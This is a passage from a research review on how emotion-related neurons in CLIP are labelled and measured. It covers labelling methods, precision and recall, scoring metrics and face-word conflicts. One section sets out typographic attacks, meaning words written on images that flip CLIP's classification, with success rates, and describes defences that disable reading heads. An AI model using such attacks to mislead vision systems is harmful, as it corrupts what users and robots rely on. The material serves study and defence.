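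| Label | Fits this neuron's pictures | Fits any neuron's pictures | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shock" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 0.00 |
| "open mouth" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.64 | 0.24 |
| "internet reaction image" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.00 | −0.69 |

With the large penalty "shock" wins because it is distinctive, and with the small one "open mouth" wins because it fits more of the pictures. The activations are the same in both cases. (With CLIP-Dissect's default list, the contest wouldn't take place at all, because the list contains only single words.)

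These methods have made errors that could also affect emotion labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early neuron "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. Human annotators also mislabelled the blue neuron as "underwater". Labelling a neuron "shock" when it detects open mouths would be the same kind of error. MILAN sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the highlighted region, or gives vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns", and it once mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes.

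MILAN was trained on descriptions of neurons from seven networks. None of these is a CLIP model, and all were trained on pictures of objects and places, so the descriptions may rarely mention emotions. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such labels, also lists the dependence on this dataset as a limitation. *DeViL* (2023), a method that came after MILAN, was trained on the same descriptions, and its labels matched human wording only slightly better than MILAN's (0.382 against 0.362 on a standard measure of text similarity).

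Using CLIP-Dissect to label CLIP's own neurons would add circularity. Oikarinen and Weng avoided this in their main experiments, which labelled networks trained on ImageNet and Places365. Suppose CLIP's "shocked" neuron detects open mouths, and CLIP matches gaping faces with the word "shock" partly because of this neuron. CLIP would then give every picture of an open mouth a high score for "shock", even one of a patient at the dentist. Those scores would match the neuron's activations, so CLIP-Dissect would label the neuron "shock". The label would appear to confirm that the neuron detects shock, even though it came from CLIP's own confusion of shock with open mouths.

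CLIP-Dissect's labels can depend heavily on CLIP's associations. Using a set of pictures with no birds, it found the right species for 22 of 59 bird units in an image classifier. For one heron unit, it used only pictures of things like dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful if the associations are right, but it means the method can assign an emotion to a neuron without any picture of that emotion.

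Oikarinen and Weng designed their method so that another model could replace CLIP as the labeller. This would avoid the circularity of using the neuron to help choose its own label. But a model trained on similar web captions would probably still have learned to associate gaping faces with the word "shocked", so its agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

More recent work uses a general-purpose model to label neurons. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA 1.5, a language model that receives pictures through a CLIP image encoder. Its language part has 352,256 neurons of the kind they looked at. They ran 23,000 pictures with descriptions through the model and kept the 50 that most activated each neuron. They then gave GPT-4o some of these pictures, with the more active patches made more visible, along with the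 activations on the words, and GPT-4o proposed an explanation of the neuron.

To check an explanation for a neuron that responds to pictures, Xu and colleagues gave it to Grounded SAM 2, a program that outlines whatever a phrase names. They counted the outlined area as 1 and the rest as 0, and correlated the result with the neuron's real activations. This is better than choosing a label by eye, because the label has to predict where the neuron is active. It suits their example, "concept related to lamps", because a lamp has an outline. It's less clear whether a program should outline the eyes, the whole face, or the letters "OMG!" for "shock". An "open mouth" is easier to outline, so a test like this could favour that physical label even for a neuron that responds to the emotion in all its forms.

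## How selective an emotion neuron is

Even a well-chosen label doesn't establish how closely a neuron's activity follows it. A neuron labelled "sadness" might respond to nearly every sad picture and thousands of others, or to a few sad pictures and nothing else. Both could produce the same top examples. Selectivity is the extent to which a neuron responds to what its label names and not to other things, and describing it takes two numbers.

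### Precision and recall

Choose an activation level. Let $A$ be the set of images that activate the neuron to at least that level, and let $S$ be the set of images that fit its label. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap S|}{|A|}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap S|}{|S|}$$

Precision is the share of the activating images that fit the label, and recall is the share of the fitting images that activate the neuron. Take an invented "sadness" neuron and a collection of 1,000,000 images, 10,000 of which show sadness:

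| Activation level | Sad images that reach it | Other images that reach it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 3,000 | 990 | 75% | 30% |
| lower | 6,000 | 29,700 | 17% | 60% |

Judged only by its strong activations, this neuron seems fairly good at detecting sadness, though it misses many sad images. But five out of six images that activate it at the lower level have nothing to do with sadness. A precision figure therefore means little without the activation level at which it was measured.

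Precision also depends on how common sad images are in the collection. At the lower level, the neuron responds to 60% of the sad images and only 3% of the others, but its precision is still low because the others outnumber the sad ones by 99 to 1. If half the collection were sad, its precision at the same level would be 95%. A test set of emotional faces can therefore make a neuron look much more precise than it would be on ordinary pictures from the web.

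*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Of the 60 images that most activated the unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But the collection had 1,241 images of monarchs, so recall was only 5%, and 72 of the monarch images didn't activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best balanced detecting monarchs with rejecting other images, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else.

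How selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is, they say, a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable requires more hits than misses (recall above 50%) and more hits than false alarms (precision above 50%) at the same activation level. The invented sadness neuron meets only one of these conditions at each level in the table.

### The mental illness neuron

Goh and colleagues studied one emotion-related neuron, which they labelled "mental illness", across its whole range of activations. It responds to images that contain words for negative mental states ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely", "stressed"), words from clinical treatment ("psychology", "mental", "disorder", "therapy"), and pejoratives ("insane", "psycho"). It responds more weakly to pictures of drugs, faces that look sad or stressed, and the names of negative emotions.

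The label fits the strongest activations best. At low-to-middle activations, the neuron represents common negative emotions such as sadness, which is one reason the team discussed it alongside the emotion neurons. They also note that people use "depressed" for non-clinical states, and that the neuron contributes to emotion words such as "stressed" and "anxious".

Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so "sadness" may well be the better description for a typical picture that activates this neuron. A photograph of a tired commuter staring out of a bus window could activate it a little, and so match captions about mental illness slightly better, although nothing in the picture indicates an illness. Goh and colleagues treat neurons for sensitive subjects like this one as a warning sign of possible bias, but note that such a neuron doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced.

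The strongest negative activations come from exercise, sports and music events. Many pet and travel photographs also give negative values. The ReLU removes these values before they reach the embedding, but they still help with labelling the neuron, because they suggest that its full range runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. That would make it look like a valence neuron with a clinical extreme.

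The difference could partly reflect the contrast between printed text and snapshots instead of valence. The words come from posters, book covers and similar items, whereas the pictures with negative values are mostly photographs of days out. Comparing a wordless photograph of someone crying alone with a poster that reads "football practice tonight" would help to separate these explanations. If the neuron follows valence, the photograph should activate it more.

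### How the plot was made

The claims about what this neuron responds to are based on a conditional probability plot, which shows what share of the images at each activation level belongs to each of several categories. To make the plot, the team divided the range between the neuron's most negative and most positive activations into buckets of equal width. They then went through images from the same distribution as CLIP's training data until each bucket had a fixed number. They had to check millions of images to fill the outermost buckets.

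A labeller then looked at the images without seeing their activations, chose categories that stood out, and sorted each image into one of them. According to the article's credits, Nick Cammarata made these plots for the Trump neuron, the mental illness neuron and a regional neuron, and labelled more than 1,500 images. The Trump plot used about 650 images and the regional plot more than 400, so the mental illness plot presumably used about 450.

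The labeller couldn't see the activations, which is a strength because he couldn't knowingly be more generous to images that activated the neuron strongly. But he wasn't blind to the hypothesis, because the team's ideas about the neuron informed the categories. A second labeller might also have drawn the line between "sad" and "mentally ill" differently.

The method's main advantage is that it shows how what a neuron responds to changes with activation strength, which a page of top examples would hide. The regional neuron for part of Africa responds most strongly to things like flags and country names, but at medium activations it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but present in every picture of a person, while flags are strong evidence but rare. The mental illness neuron may work similarly, with sad faces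 as common, weak evidence and clinical words as rare, strong evidence.

Goh and colleagues state the method's chief limit themselves: the plots show precision but not recall. The reason is the equal number of images per bucket. Suppose a collection of a million images divides like this, with invented numbers:

| Activation | Images in the collection | Share about mental illness | Number about mental illness |
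|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| medium | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| zero or below | 949,000 | 1% | 9,490 |

Only 6% of the images about mental illness are in the strong bucket, and more than half don't activate the neuron. The plot would leave this out because it would show only the third column, which makes the neuron look excellent. A labeller who saw 50 images from the bottom row would have a 60% chance of seeing none about mental illness.

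Cammarata had used the method earlier on a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to curves, sorting over 800 images by hand. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) explains why that study gave no precision-recall curve either. Most images activate the neuron weakly or not at all, so labelling errors among them would dominate the estimate of recall. In the table above, a labeller who wrongly marked 1% of the bottom row as about mental illness would roughly double the number of cases there.

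Cammarata and colleagues instead calculated how much each activation level contributed to the neuron's total activation, by multiplying the level by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The same calculation for the mental illness neuron would show whether clinical content or ordinary sadness accounts for more of its activity, but Goh and colleagues don't report it.

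Researchers can also estimate recall by first collecting pictures of a category and then measuring how strongly they activate the neuron. The team did this for the Trump neuron, using an image search for various people giving a speech at a microphone. They caution that pictures found this way may not be representative. That problem would probably be worse for mental illness, because a search for "depression" is likely to return many stock photographs of people with their heads in their hands.

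### The neurons without a plot

The article reports that more than 90% of the images that activate the Trump neuron above 30 standard deviations are related to Trump. Its text gives no such percentage for the mental illness neuron. The "happy", "shocked" and "crying" neurons have neither a percentage nor a plot, so their selectivity is unknown. The published examples are consistent with anything from a precise neuron with good recall to one like the monarch butterfly unit.

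No later measurement of these CLIP neurons has turned up, though one may exist in a paper on another subject. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) gives a colour selectivity index for single neurons in CLIP's image encoder. The index measures how much a neuron's activation drops when the 100 image patches that most activate it are converted to greyscale. One could adapt this to emotion by editing a smile into a neutral expression and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. The index would then measure how much the neuron depends on the smile, but not how many smiles it fails to respond to.

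*TinyEmo* (2024) rates each neuron by the share of its top 50 activations that belong to one sentiment class. As in the butterfly case, this measures precision at the very top of the neuron's activation range. The neurons are in the model's projector, which comes after the image encoder.

The closest later work studies newer models that combine a language model with image or sound input. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) records how often each neuron is active for each emotion, assigns the neuron to the emotion with the highest frequency, and scores it by the margin over the second highest. A neuron that is active for 60% of sad faces and 55% of fearful ones therefore scores 0.05, while one that is active for 20% of sad faces and 5% of fearful ones, its second highest, scores 0.15 even though it is inactive for most sad faces.

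This is a sensible way to separate one emotion from another, but it compares emotions only with each other. A neuron could have a large margin for sadness and still respond to rain, old photographs or hospital corridors. The researchers also select the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, so they would get "emotion-sensitive" neurons even if none were very selective.

Which neurons count as selective depends on the measure. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) ranks the neurons of a vision-language model in four ways. One compares a neuron's average response to an emotion with its average over all the images, and another measures how the neuron's responses are spread across the emotions. The rankings disagree, which the paper treats as informative because each captures a different sense of "emotion-sensitive". That seems fair, but a statement such as "this neuron is selective for fear" is then incomplete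 without the measure used.

### Neurons with more than one subject

Some of the 50 neurons that Goh and colleagues checked are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If some emotion neurons are polysemantic, their labels describe only part of what they respond to.

Suppose the invented sadness neuron also responds to saddles, and that 3,000 pictures of saddles reach the high level. Precision for "sadness" falls from 75% to 43%, while recall stays at 30%. Measuring precision would reveal the problem, but only if the collection contains saddles. A page of top examples might still miss it, because the sad pictures could all activate the neuron slightly more than the saddles do.

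Goh and colleagues noticed that the subjects of a polysemantic neuron in CLIP are often suspiciously linked. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and another to actors and velociraptors. They call these neurons "conjoined". The subjects overlap superficially in one facet, such as spelling, and the neuron then responds to each of them in other forms too. A conjoined sadness neuron might respond to the word "saddle" because of its first three letters, and also to photographs of saddles.

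The researchers have several guesses about the cause of the overlap. It could be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet distinguish the two words. The network may still have trouble distinguishing them in some cases, such as when the letters are very large. Sharing a neuron could also be an efficient way to fit many subjects into a limited number of neurons. The researchers haven't ruled out coincidence either, because each subject has so many facets that some pairs are bound to overlap.

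It isn't always clear whether a neuron is polysemantic. The mental illness neuron responds to therapy, loneliness, drugs and the word "psycho". Most people would see these as related, so one can treat the weaker responses as associations, like the Trump neuron's weak response to Mike Pence. But this depends on human judgement of what is related, and a headache drug isn't obviously related to loneliness.

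Spelling could also play a part, because "psychology" and "psycho" share their first six letters, though it can't explain "lonely" or "anxiety". One test would be to render "psychic" and "psychedelic" and see whether they activate the neuron more than other words with similarly weak links to mental illness. If they do, part of the response to "psycho" probably comes from its letters. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, are one attempt to separate such mixtures.

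### Scores that fail simple checks

To compare labels, researchers usually want one score that combines precision and recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, brought 18 scores from earlier work and standard statistics into one framework and tested whether each could detect a label that is too narrow or too broad. (They use the words the other way round: their "recall" is precision as defined here, and their "precision" is recall.)

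An invented neuron that responds to all 10,000 sad images in the collection and to nothing else shows the problem. Here are three possible labels for it:

| Label | Images that fit | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "crying" | 5,000, all sad | 50% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.50 |
| "sadness" | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "unpleasant emotion" | 20,000, including all the sad ones | 100% | 50% | 99.0% | 0.50 |

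Intersection over union (IoU) is clearly higher for "sadness", the right label, than for the broader or narrower one. It divides the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. Precision alone can't distinguish "sadness" from the broader label, and recall alone can't distinguish it from the narrower one. Accuracy, the share of all images for which the label and the neuron agree, hardly changes from label to label, because most images neither fit the label nor activate the neuron.

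For the missing labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues took the right label for a neuron and randomly removed half of the images from the set marked as fitting it. For the extra labels test, they added random other images until the set was twice its original size. A useful score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests, which covered both real neurons in vision and language models and idealised ones.

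Five scores passed: IoU, F1-score (which is closely related to IoU), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under a precision-recall curve. Checking whether a neuron's top images fit the label is probably the most common way to evaluate labels, but it failed the extra labels test because its score didn't fall for any neuron. Correlation also failed when half the images came from the top activations and half were random, a shortcut that several studies of language models have used.

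Rare subjects caused most of the failures. When a neuron was active for more than 10% of images, almost every score could detect the extra labels, but many stopped detecting them as activations became rarer. Scores for emotion neurons probably have this problem, since any one emotion appears in a small share of web images. The type of score that CLIP-Dissect and MILAN use passed with some settings and failed with others.

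The mental illness plot measures precision, so it can't show that a label is too broad. Goh and colleagues report that the strongest activations all belong to categories of "low-valence mental states". A label that broad makes high precision easier to achieve. Choosing between it and narrower labels, such as "mental illness" or the still narrower "words about mental health", requires measuring recall.

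Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. When Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they already knew, correlation was the best at ranking right labels above wrong ones. For $n$ images, let $a_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the image fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

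where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. It is 1 if the activations follow the label exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. If one treats the first invented sadness neuron as simply on or off, its correlation with "sadness" is 0.47 at the high level and 0.31 at the lower one.

### What a test of "sadness" would need

Correlation is expensive to measure because people have to judge every image. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $600 per label for the images in the study, with three raters per image. Importance sampling reduced this to 72 cents. The method chooses images more often if they are likely to affect the result, mainly those that activate the neuron strongly and probably fit the label, and then gives each one less weight to correct for this. The sample still covers the whole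 range of activations.

Rater error is harder to deal with. Oikarinen and colleagues' raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even though the researchers had picked clear subjects such as lizards. In a collection of a million images where 1% are sad, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 8,700 images as sad and wrongly mark 128,700 others. An image marked as sad by one rater would therefore have only a 6% chance of being sad. If two raters independently marked it, the chance would be 31%, and with three it would be 75%. The researchers use this calculation (Bayes' rule) to combine ratings instead of taking a majority vote.

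Labelling images for sadness would probably take more raters than labelling them for lizards. The study with professional actors showed that people change their judgement of a face when they learn the situation, so some disagreement between raters won't be error. It would make sense to set $c_i$ to the share of raters who see sadness in an image, rather than to a yes or no.

Oikarinen and colleagues got their best results by also using SigLIP, a CLIP-like model from Zhai and colleagues, to estimate in advance which images fit a label. Using SigLIP only to choose images is fairly harmless, because the weights correct for the choice. Using its output as a starting estimate of whether an image is sad is riskier for a neuron inside CLIP, because that would bring back some of the circularity that affects automatic labels. Sampling by the neuron's activation alone avoids this problem, and they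 found that it also works reasonably well.

The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as sadness. The rendered word "grief", a slumped figure and a funeral could all count, but it would be better to record them separately, so that a neuron that responds only to words isn't mistaken for a general sadness neuron. The test images should include many near misses, such as tired faces, tears of joy, gloomy landscapes and the word "saddle". They should also differ from the images that suggested the label, or the test would partly repeat the original evidence. The label "sadness" should fit the neuron's responses to the test images better than either "crying" or "unpleasant emotion" does.

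Even a neuron's highest-scoring label may have a low score. In the crowdsourcing study, which covered 200 neurons in two networks trained on ImageNet, the best method for choosing a single-concept label reached an average correlation of 0.19. Rater error probably lowered this figure somewhat, but it still suggests that a short label leaves out most of what a typical neuron does. Nobody knows whether short labels fit emotion neurons in CLIP better or worse.

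The mental illness neuron would be a good one to test first, since the article's text names no neuron "sad" and this one responds to sadness in its low-to-middle range. If its activations correlated better with "sadness" than with "mental illness", the current label would describe only its strongest activations.

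## Whether faces, scenes and written words drive the same unit

The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the rendered word "joy". It might detect something that the two have in common, or it might compute "smile OR word", in which case "happy" is just a convenient name for two unrelated features. Its responses could match the label closely in either case.

### A shared feature or an OR

Goh and colleagues concluded that Inception v1's neuron for cars and cat heads was a true OR, though cars and cat heads could conceivably share a visual feature. A smile and the letters "joy" look nothing alike, but people write similar captions for both. Any feature they share must therefore have come from training, in an earlier layer. To produce it, the network first had to combine two visually unrelated inputs, which is itself a kind of OR.

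The two accounts therefore differ mainly in where the paths meet. If there is a shared feature, they meet before the neuron, which receives a single signal for happy content. If the neuron computes an OR, they meet only at the neuron, and either path can activate it without the other. (A conjoined neuron, such as the one for Philadelphia and Philip, would be an OR whose parts have no meaning in common.)

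A toy model shows how the accounts could come apart. Let $f$ be the strength of the smile in a picture and $w$ the strength of the happy word, with negative values for opposites such as crying. Both accounts need a threshold, set here at 0.5:

$$a_{\text{OR}}=\max\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(f-0.5),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(w-0.5)\big)\qquad a_{\text{shared}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(f+w-0.5)$$

| Picture | $f$ | $w$ | OR | Shared feature |
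|---|---|---|---|---|
| broad smile, no word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "joy", no face | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| broad smile with "joy" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| faint smile with a blurred "joy" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| crying face with "happy" | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the happiness neuron, the 2021 article covers only the first two rows, where the accounts agree. The accounts differ on mixed, weak and conflicting pictures.

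Numbers like those in the last column wouldn't settle the question. A ReLU neuron adds up its inputs before applying the threshold, so one that received separate signals from a smile detector and a word detector could produce the same numbers. Numbers like those in the OR column would be more informative, because the word would then have its full effect even on a picture of someone crying.

A face on the left and a word on the right can also activate the neuron at different points of its 9 by 9 grid. If so, the neuron would seem to add the two cues when the 81 values are averaged, and to compute an OR when their maximum is taken, even if it never combined the cues. Writing the word across the face would reduce this problem.

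### Words that override the picture

There is much more evidence on how CLIP as a whole handles a word that contradicts the picture. Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects, and CLIP often classified the object as the thing named on the label. To measure how often these typographic attacks work, they added a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled object photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it made the target class the most likely. Before the attacks, the classifier got 74.2% of the photographs right.

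| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates don't describe a typical word, because the team searched for texts that work well. They tried short class names by brute force and looked for neurons that respond to particular words. For example, the neuron for piggy banks also responds to "price" and "cheap", and the one for waste containers to "garbage".

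The attacks are better evidence for shared neurons than they might seem, because the success rates in the table are for a linear classifier that didn't use CLIP's text encoder. It had learned from ImageNet photographs which image features go with which class, so "meow" can change the answer to "Siamese cat" only by producing features that the classifier associates with photographs of Siamese cats. Some ImageNet photographs contain writing, and the classifier could have learned "trash" from labelled bins, but this seems unlikely for "meow". Pictures and words must therefore converge somewhere in the image encoder, but both accounts predict this, so the attacks don't distinguish between them.

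Another kind of conflict arises when a word names one colour but is printed in another. Psychologists have used this conflict since J. Ridley Stroop's experiments of 1935. People asked to name the ink colour are slower and make more mistakes when "RED" is printed in blue. CLIP can't take longer over a hard picture, so Goh and colleagues measured how often it made mistakes and found a very high error rate.

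In a later study, *Color in Visual-Language Models*, CLIP gave the colour named by the written word for 81.1% of pictures with a white background and the colour of the font for only 16.7%. With coloured backgrounds, it gave the colour named by the word for 59.5%, the background colour for 38.0% and the font colour for 2.4%. CLIP did no better on the font colour with any of the five caption wordings the researchers tried.

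*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used separate captions for the word ("The text says RED") and for the ink. On 90 pictures where the word and the ink colour conflicted, CLIP picked the right word 97.8% of the time and the right ink 20% of the time. Guessing among ten colours would give 10%. SigLIP-2, a newer model of a similar kind, scored 100% on the word and 5.6% on the ink.

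CLIP's answer also depended on how visible the word was. It matched the word in 88% of pictures when the contrast between letters and background was high, 83% when it was medium, and 68% when it was low. When the letters blended completely into the background, the share was zero. This gradual decline suggests that CLIP's answer depends on the relative strength of the word and the ink, rather than on a fixed rule that the word wins. But the figures are averages over many pictures, so the answer for each picture could still have switched abruptly, at a different contrast for each.

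Their tests with meaningless words matter for emotion. When the team replaced the colour words with scrambled ones such as "GRIV", CLIP gave the ink colour about 78% of the time. But when they printed "zarp" and added it to the list of possible colours, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. Since "zarp" means nothing, CLIP must have matched the letters in the picture with the letters in the caption.

CLIP might likewise prefer the caption "a happy person" for a picture of a crying face with "happy" written on it. The cause could be the happiness neuron, or neurons that respond to letter patterns and have nothing to do with happiness. A test therefore has to measure the happiness neuron's activation as well as CLIP's choice of caption.

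CLIP might not follow a written word that conflicts with a facial expression. On more realistic generated images, Teker and colleagues got mixed results. CLIP followed the word on a red "EXIT" sign but the colour on a green "STOP" sign, apparently depending on which was more conspicuous. CLIP also represents ink colour weakly. Its embedding vectors for ink colours were less than half as long as those for words (2.99 against 6.36), and they all pointed in similar directions. Facial expressions matter more for captions than ink colour does, so CLIP may well represent them better.

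Models that combine an image encoder with a language model vary a lot. One of them, Qwen2-VL, named the ink colour correctly for 24% to 97% of pictures, depending on the wording of the question. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that 37 of 43 models did about equally well on word and colour. But typographic attacks still work on many newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on attacks against household robots, cites an average accuracy drop of 26% across 99 vision-language models on the SCAM benchmark.

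### Sorting neurons by colour and by word

The colour study also looked at single neurons in CLIP's image encoder. The researchers wrote 11 colour names in 10 font colours on 9 background colours, never using the same colour twice in one picture. For each neuron they took the $N$ pictures that activate it most and computed a Color-Label Selectivity Index:

$$f_c=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} a_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} a_l}$$

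Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on a picture. The denominator sums over all $N$ pictures, and the numerator sums over only the $N_c$ pictures that contain the colour label $c$, for example as the written word. If pictures with the written word "red" supply 90% of a neuron's total activation, its index for the word "red" is 0.9. Its index for red as a font colour is then at most 0.1, so the neuron responds to the word rather than the colour.

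The researchers sorted the neurons into types on this basis:

| Type | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| colour | one colour, whether in the font or the background |
| any word | writing of any kind |
| colour word | one colour name, whatever colour the letters are |
| colour multimodal | one colour as word, font and background |

They set aside neurons that respond to these pictures at less than half of their maximum on ImageNet.

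Neurons for colour words became more common in deeper layers. Multimodal neurons were less common, and some appeared even in shallow layers. Finding multimodal neurons there surprised the researchers, because earlier reports had concerned deep layers and high-level subjects. The result suggests that a word and a visual property can activate the same neuron well before the last layer.

No colour occurs twice in one picture, so a neuron's three index scores for red (as word, font and background) can't add up to more than 1. A neuron that responds equally to all three therefore gets only about a third for each. The paper calls the required scores "high" but gives no cut-off, so it's hard to say how evenly its multimodal neurons respond. The pictures also never show the word "red" in red letters, so one can't tell whether a neuron's responses to the word and the colour add up, which is one of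 the cases where the shared-feature and OR accounts differ.

### The missing test with faces

Researchers could adapt this design to emotion quite easily. They could photograph people posing the six expressions on Ekman's list and write each of the six emotion words across each face, which would give 6 matching pictures and 30 conflicting ones per person. The controls would be scrambled words, illegible words, faces without words and words without faces. Researchers could then test whether a neuron responds to happy faces whatever word is written on them, or to the word "happy" on any face.

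Nobody seems to have published a test of CLIP on faces paired with conflicting emotion words, either for single neurons or for the whole model. Cheng and Huang (2013) ran such a test on people in *Emotional Conflict Effect in the Face-word Stroop Task*, showing them emotional faces with emotion words for either 150 or 1,500 milliseconds. Conflicting words disturbed judgements of the faces at 150 milliseconds but not at 1,500, while conflicting faces didn't disturb judgements of the words at either duration. If CLIP behaved similarly, the word "happy" would alter its classification of a crying face more than the face would alter its reading of the word.

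The closest test on recent AI models seems to be *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), which uses recordings of speakers whose words and tone of voice convey different emotions. The researchers place the words and the voice on scales such as valence and arousal, then convert the distance between them into a probability that the two conflict. Researchers could use the same score for pictures of faces with words on them, since "upset" on a sad face conflicts less than "overjoyed" does.

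### Where CLIP reads

Another approach is to find the parts of CLIP that represent written words and test whether they also represent what the picture shows. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, did this in CLIP models with vision transformers. They wrote a wrong label on each photograph and trained two linear classifiers on every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written label. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the label stayed low at first, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the end.

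The sharp rise came after a few attention heads that attend mostly to the part of the picture with writing. The team switched off such heads one by one, keeping a head off only if this made the model more robust and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with misleading words by up to 22.06%.

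In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, breaking each attention head's output down into sparse features. Some features responded to pictures that look alike, such as Siamese cats, and others to pictures that shared only similar writing, such as the names "Tamron" and "Tabor". Many heads contained almost exclusively one kind of feature. When the researchers turned the attention of heads with mostly writing features away from the image patches, accuracy under typographic attack improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by up to 1%.

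If CLIP can lose much of its ability to read and still recognise objects, the two abilities must depend on partly separate components. This fits the OR account slightly better, because the word and the object seem to reach the embedding by different routes. But it doesn't rule out features that respond to both words and objects. Liu, Ye and colleagues sort heads partly by the similarity of the pictures that activate their features. A happiness feature that responds to smiles and to the word "joy" might score low on this measure and look like a reading feature, although CLIP may embed the two kinds of picture close enough together to prevent this. The method also leaves heads with middling scores unassigned, and those heads could well contain such features.

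Both teams studied objects in vision transformers, whereas OpenAI's researchers found the emotion neurons in convolutional networks. Researchers could still adapt the experiment to emotion by switching off the reading heads and checking whether the features that respond to both smiles and the word "joy" still respond to smiles. If they do, smiles reach those features by a separate route. If the response to smiles also weakens, smiles and written words probably share some of the same components.

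CLIP may well have some emotion units that respond to faces, scenes and written words alike, and others that respond to only some of these. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, compared features for the colour red with features for the word "RED" in InternVL 3.5 4B, a vision-language model. In both early and late layers, some features responded to both the colour and the word, and others to only one. Hu studied the language part of the model, using tools trained on the original language model, so the result may not hold for an image encoder. But it shows that one network can have both shared and format-specific features.

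### Whether captions are needed

All of this assumes that CLIP links faces, scenes and words because it learned from captions. Studying networks trained without captions can show how much captions contribute. In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, which learned to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into object classes. They counted each channel as a neuron and averaged its values over all positions.

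They used two standard sets of emotional pictures, IAPS and NAPS, in which each picture has a valence rating from 1 to 9. They sorted the pictures into unpleasant, neutral and pleasant, with boundaries at about 4.3 and 6.0, and dropped the unclear cases. This left 1,027 pictures from IAPS and 1,110 from NAPS, all converted to greyscale so that colour couldn't explain the results. For a category $e$ and the other two categories $f$ and $g$, they computed

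$$d'(e)=\frac{\bar X_e-\tfrac12(\bar X_f+\bar X_g)}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_f^2+\sigma_g^2)}}$$

where $\bar X$ is the neuron's mean response to a category and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its responses. The largest of the three values is the neuron's selectivity index. Suppose a neuron's mean response is 5 to pleasant pictures, 3 to neutral ones and 4 to unpleasant ones, with a variance of 4 each time. Then $d'$ is 0.61 for pleasant, −0.61 for neutral and 0 for unpleasant, so the neuron counts as pleasant with an index of 0.61.

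The three values always add up to zero, so every neuron prefers some category unless all three are exactly zero. The team therefore removed the 20% of neurons with the lowest index and kept only those that preferred the same category in both picture sets. If preferences were random and evenly spread, about a third of the neurons would prefer the same category in both sets. The trained network exceeded chance in every layer, and by more in the deeper ones. A version of VGG-16 with random weights showed only weak selectivity and, from about the fifth layer on, had fewer neurons with matching preferences than the trained network.

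Training on objects therefore seems to be enough to produce neurons that respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant pictures. But the standard is lenient, because a neuron can pass even if it responds to thousands of neutral pictures, as long as its average response is higher for pleasant ones. Such a neuron would probably do badly on the precision and recall tests that a label like "happy" should pass.

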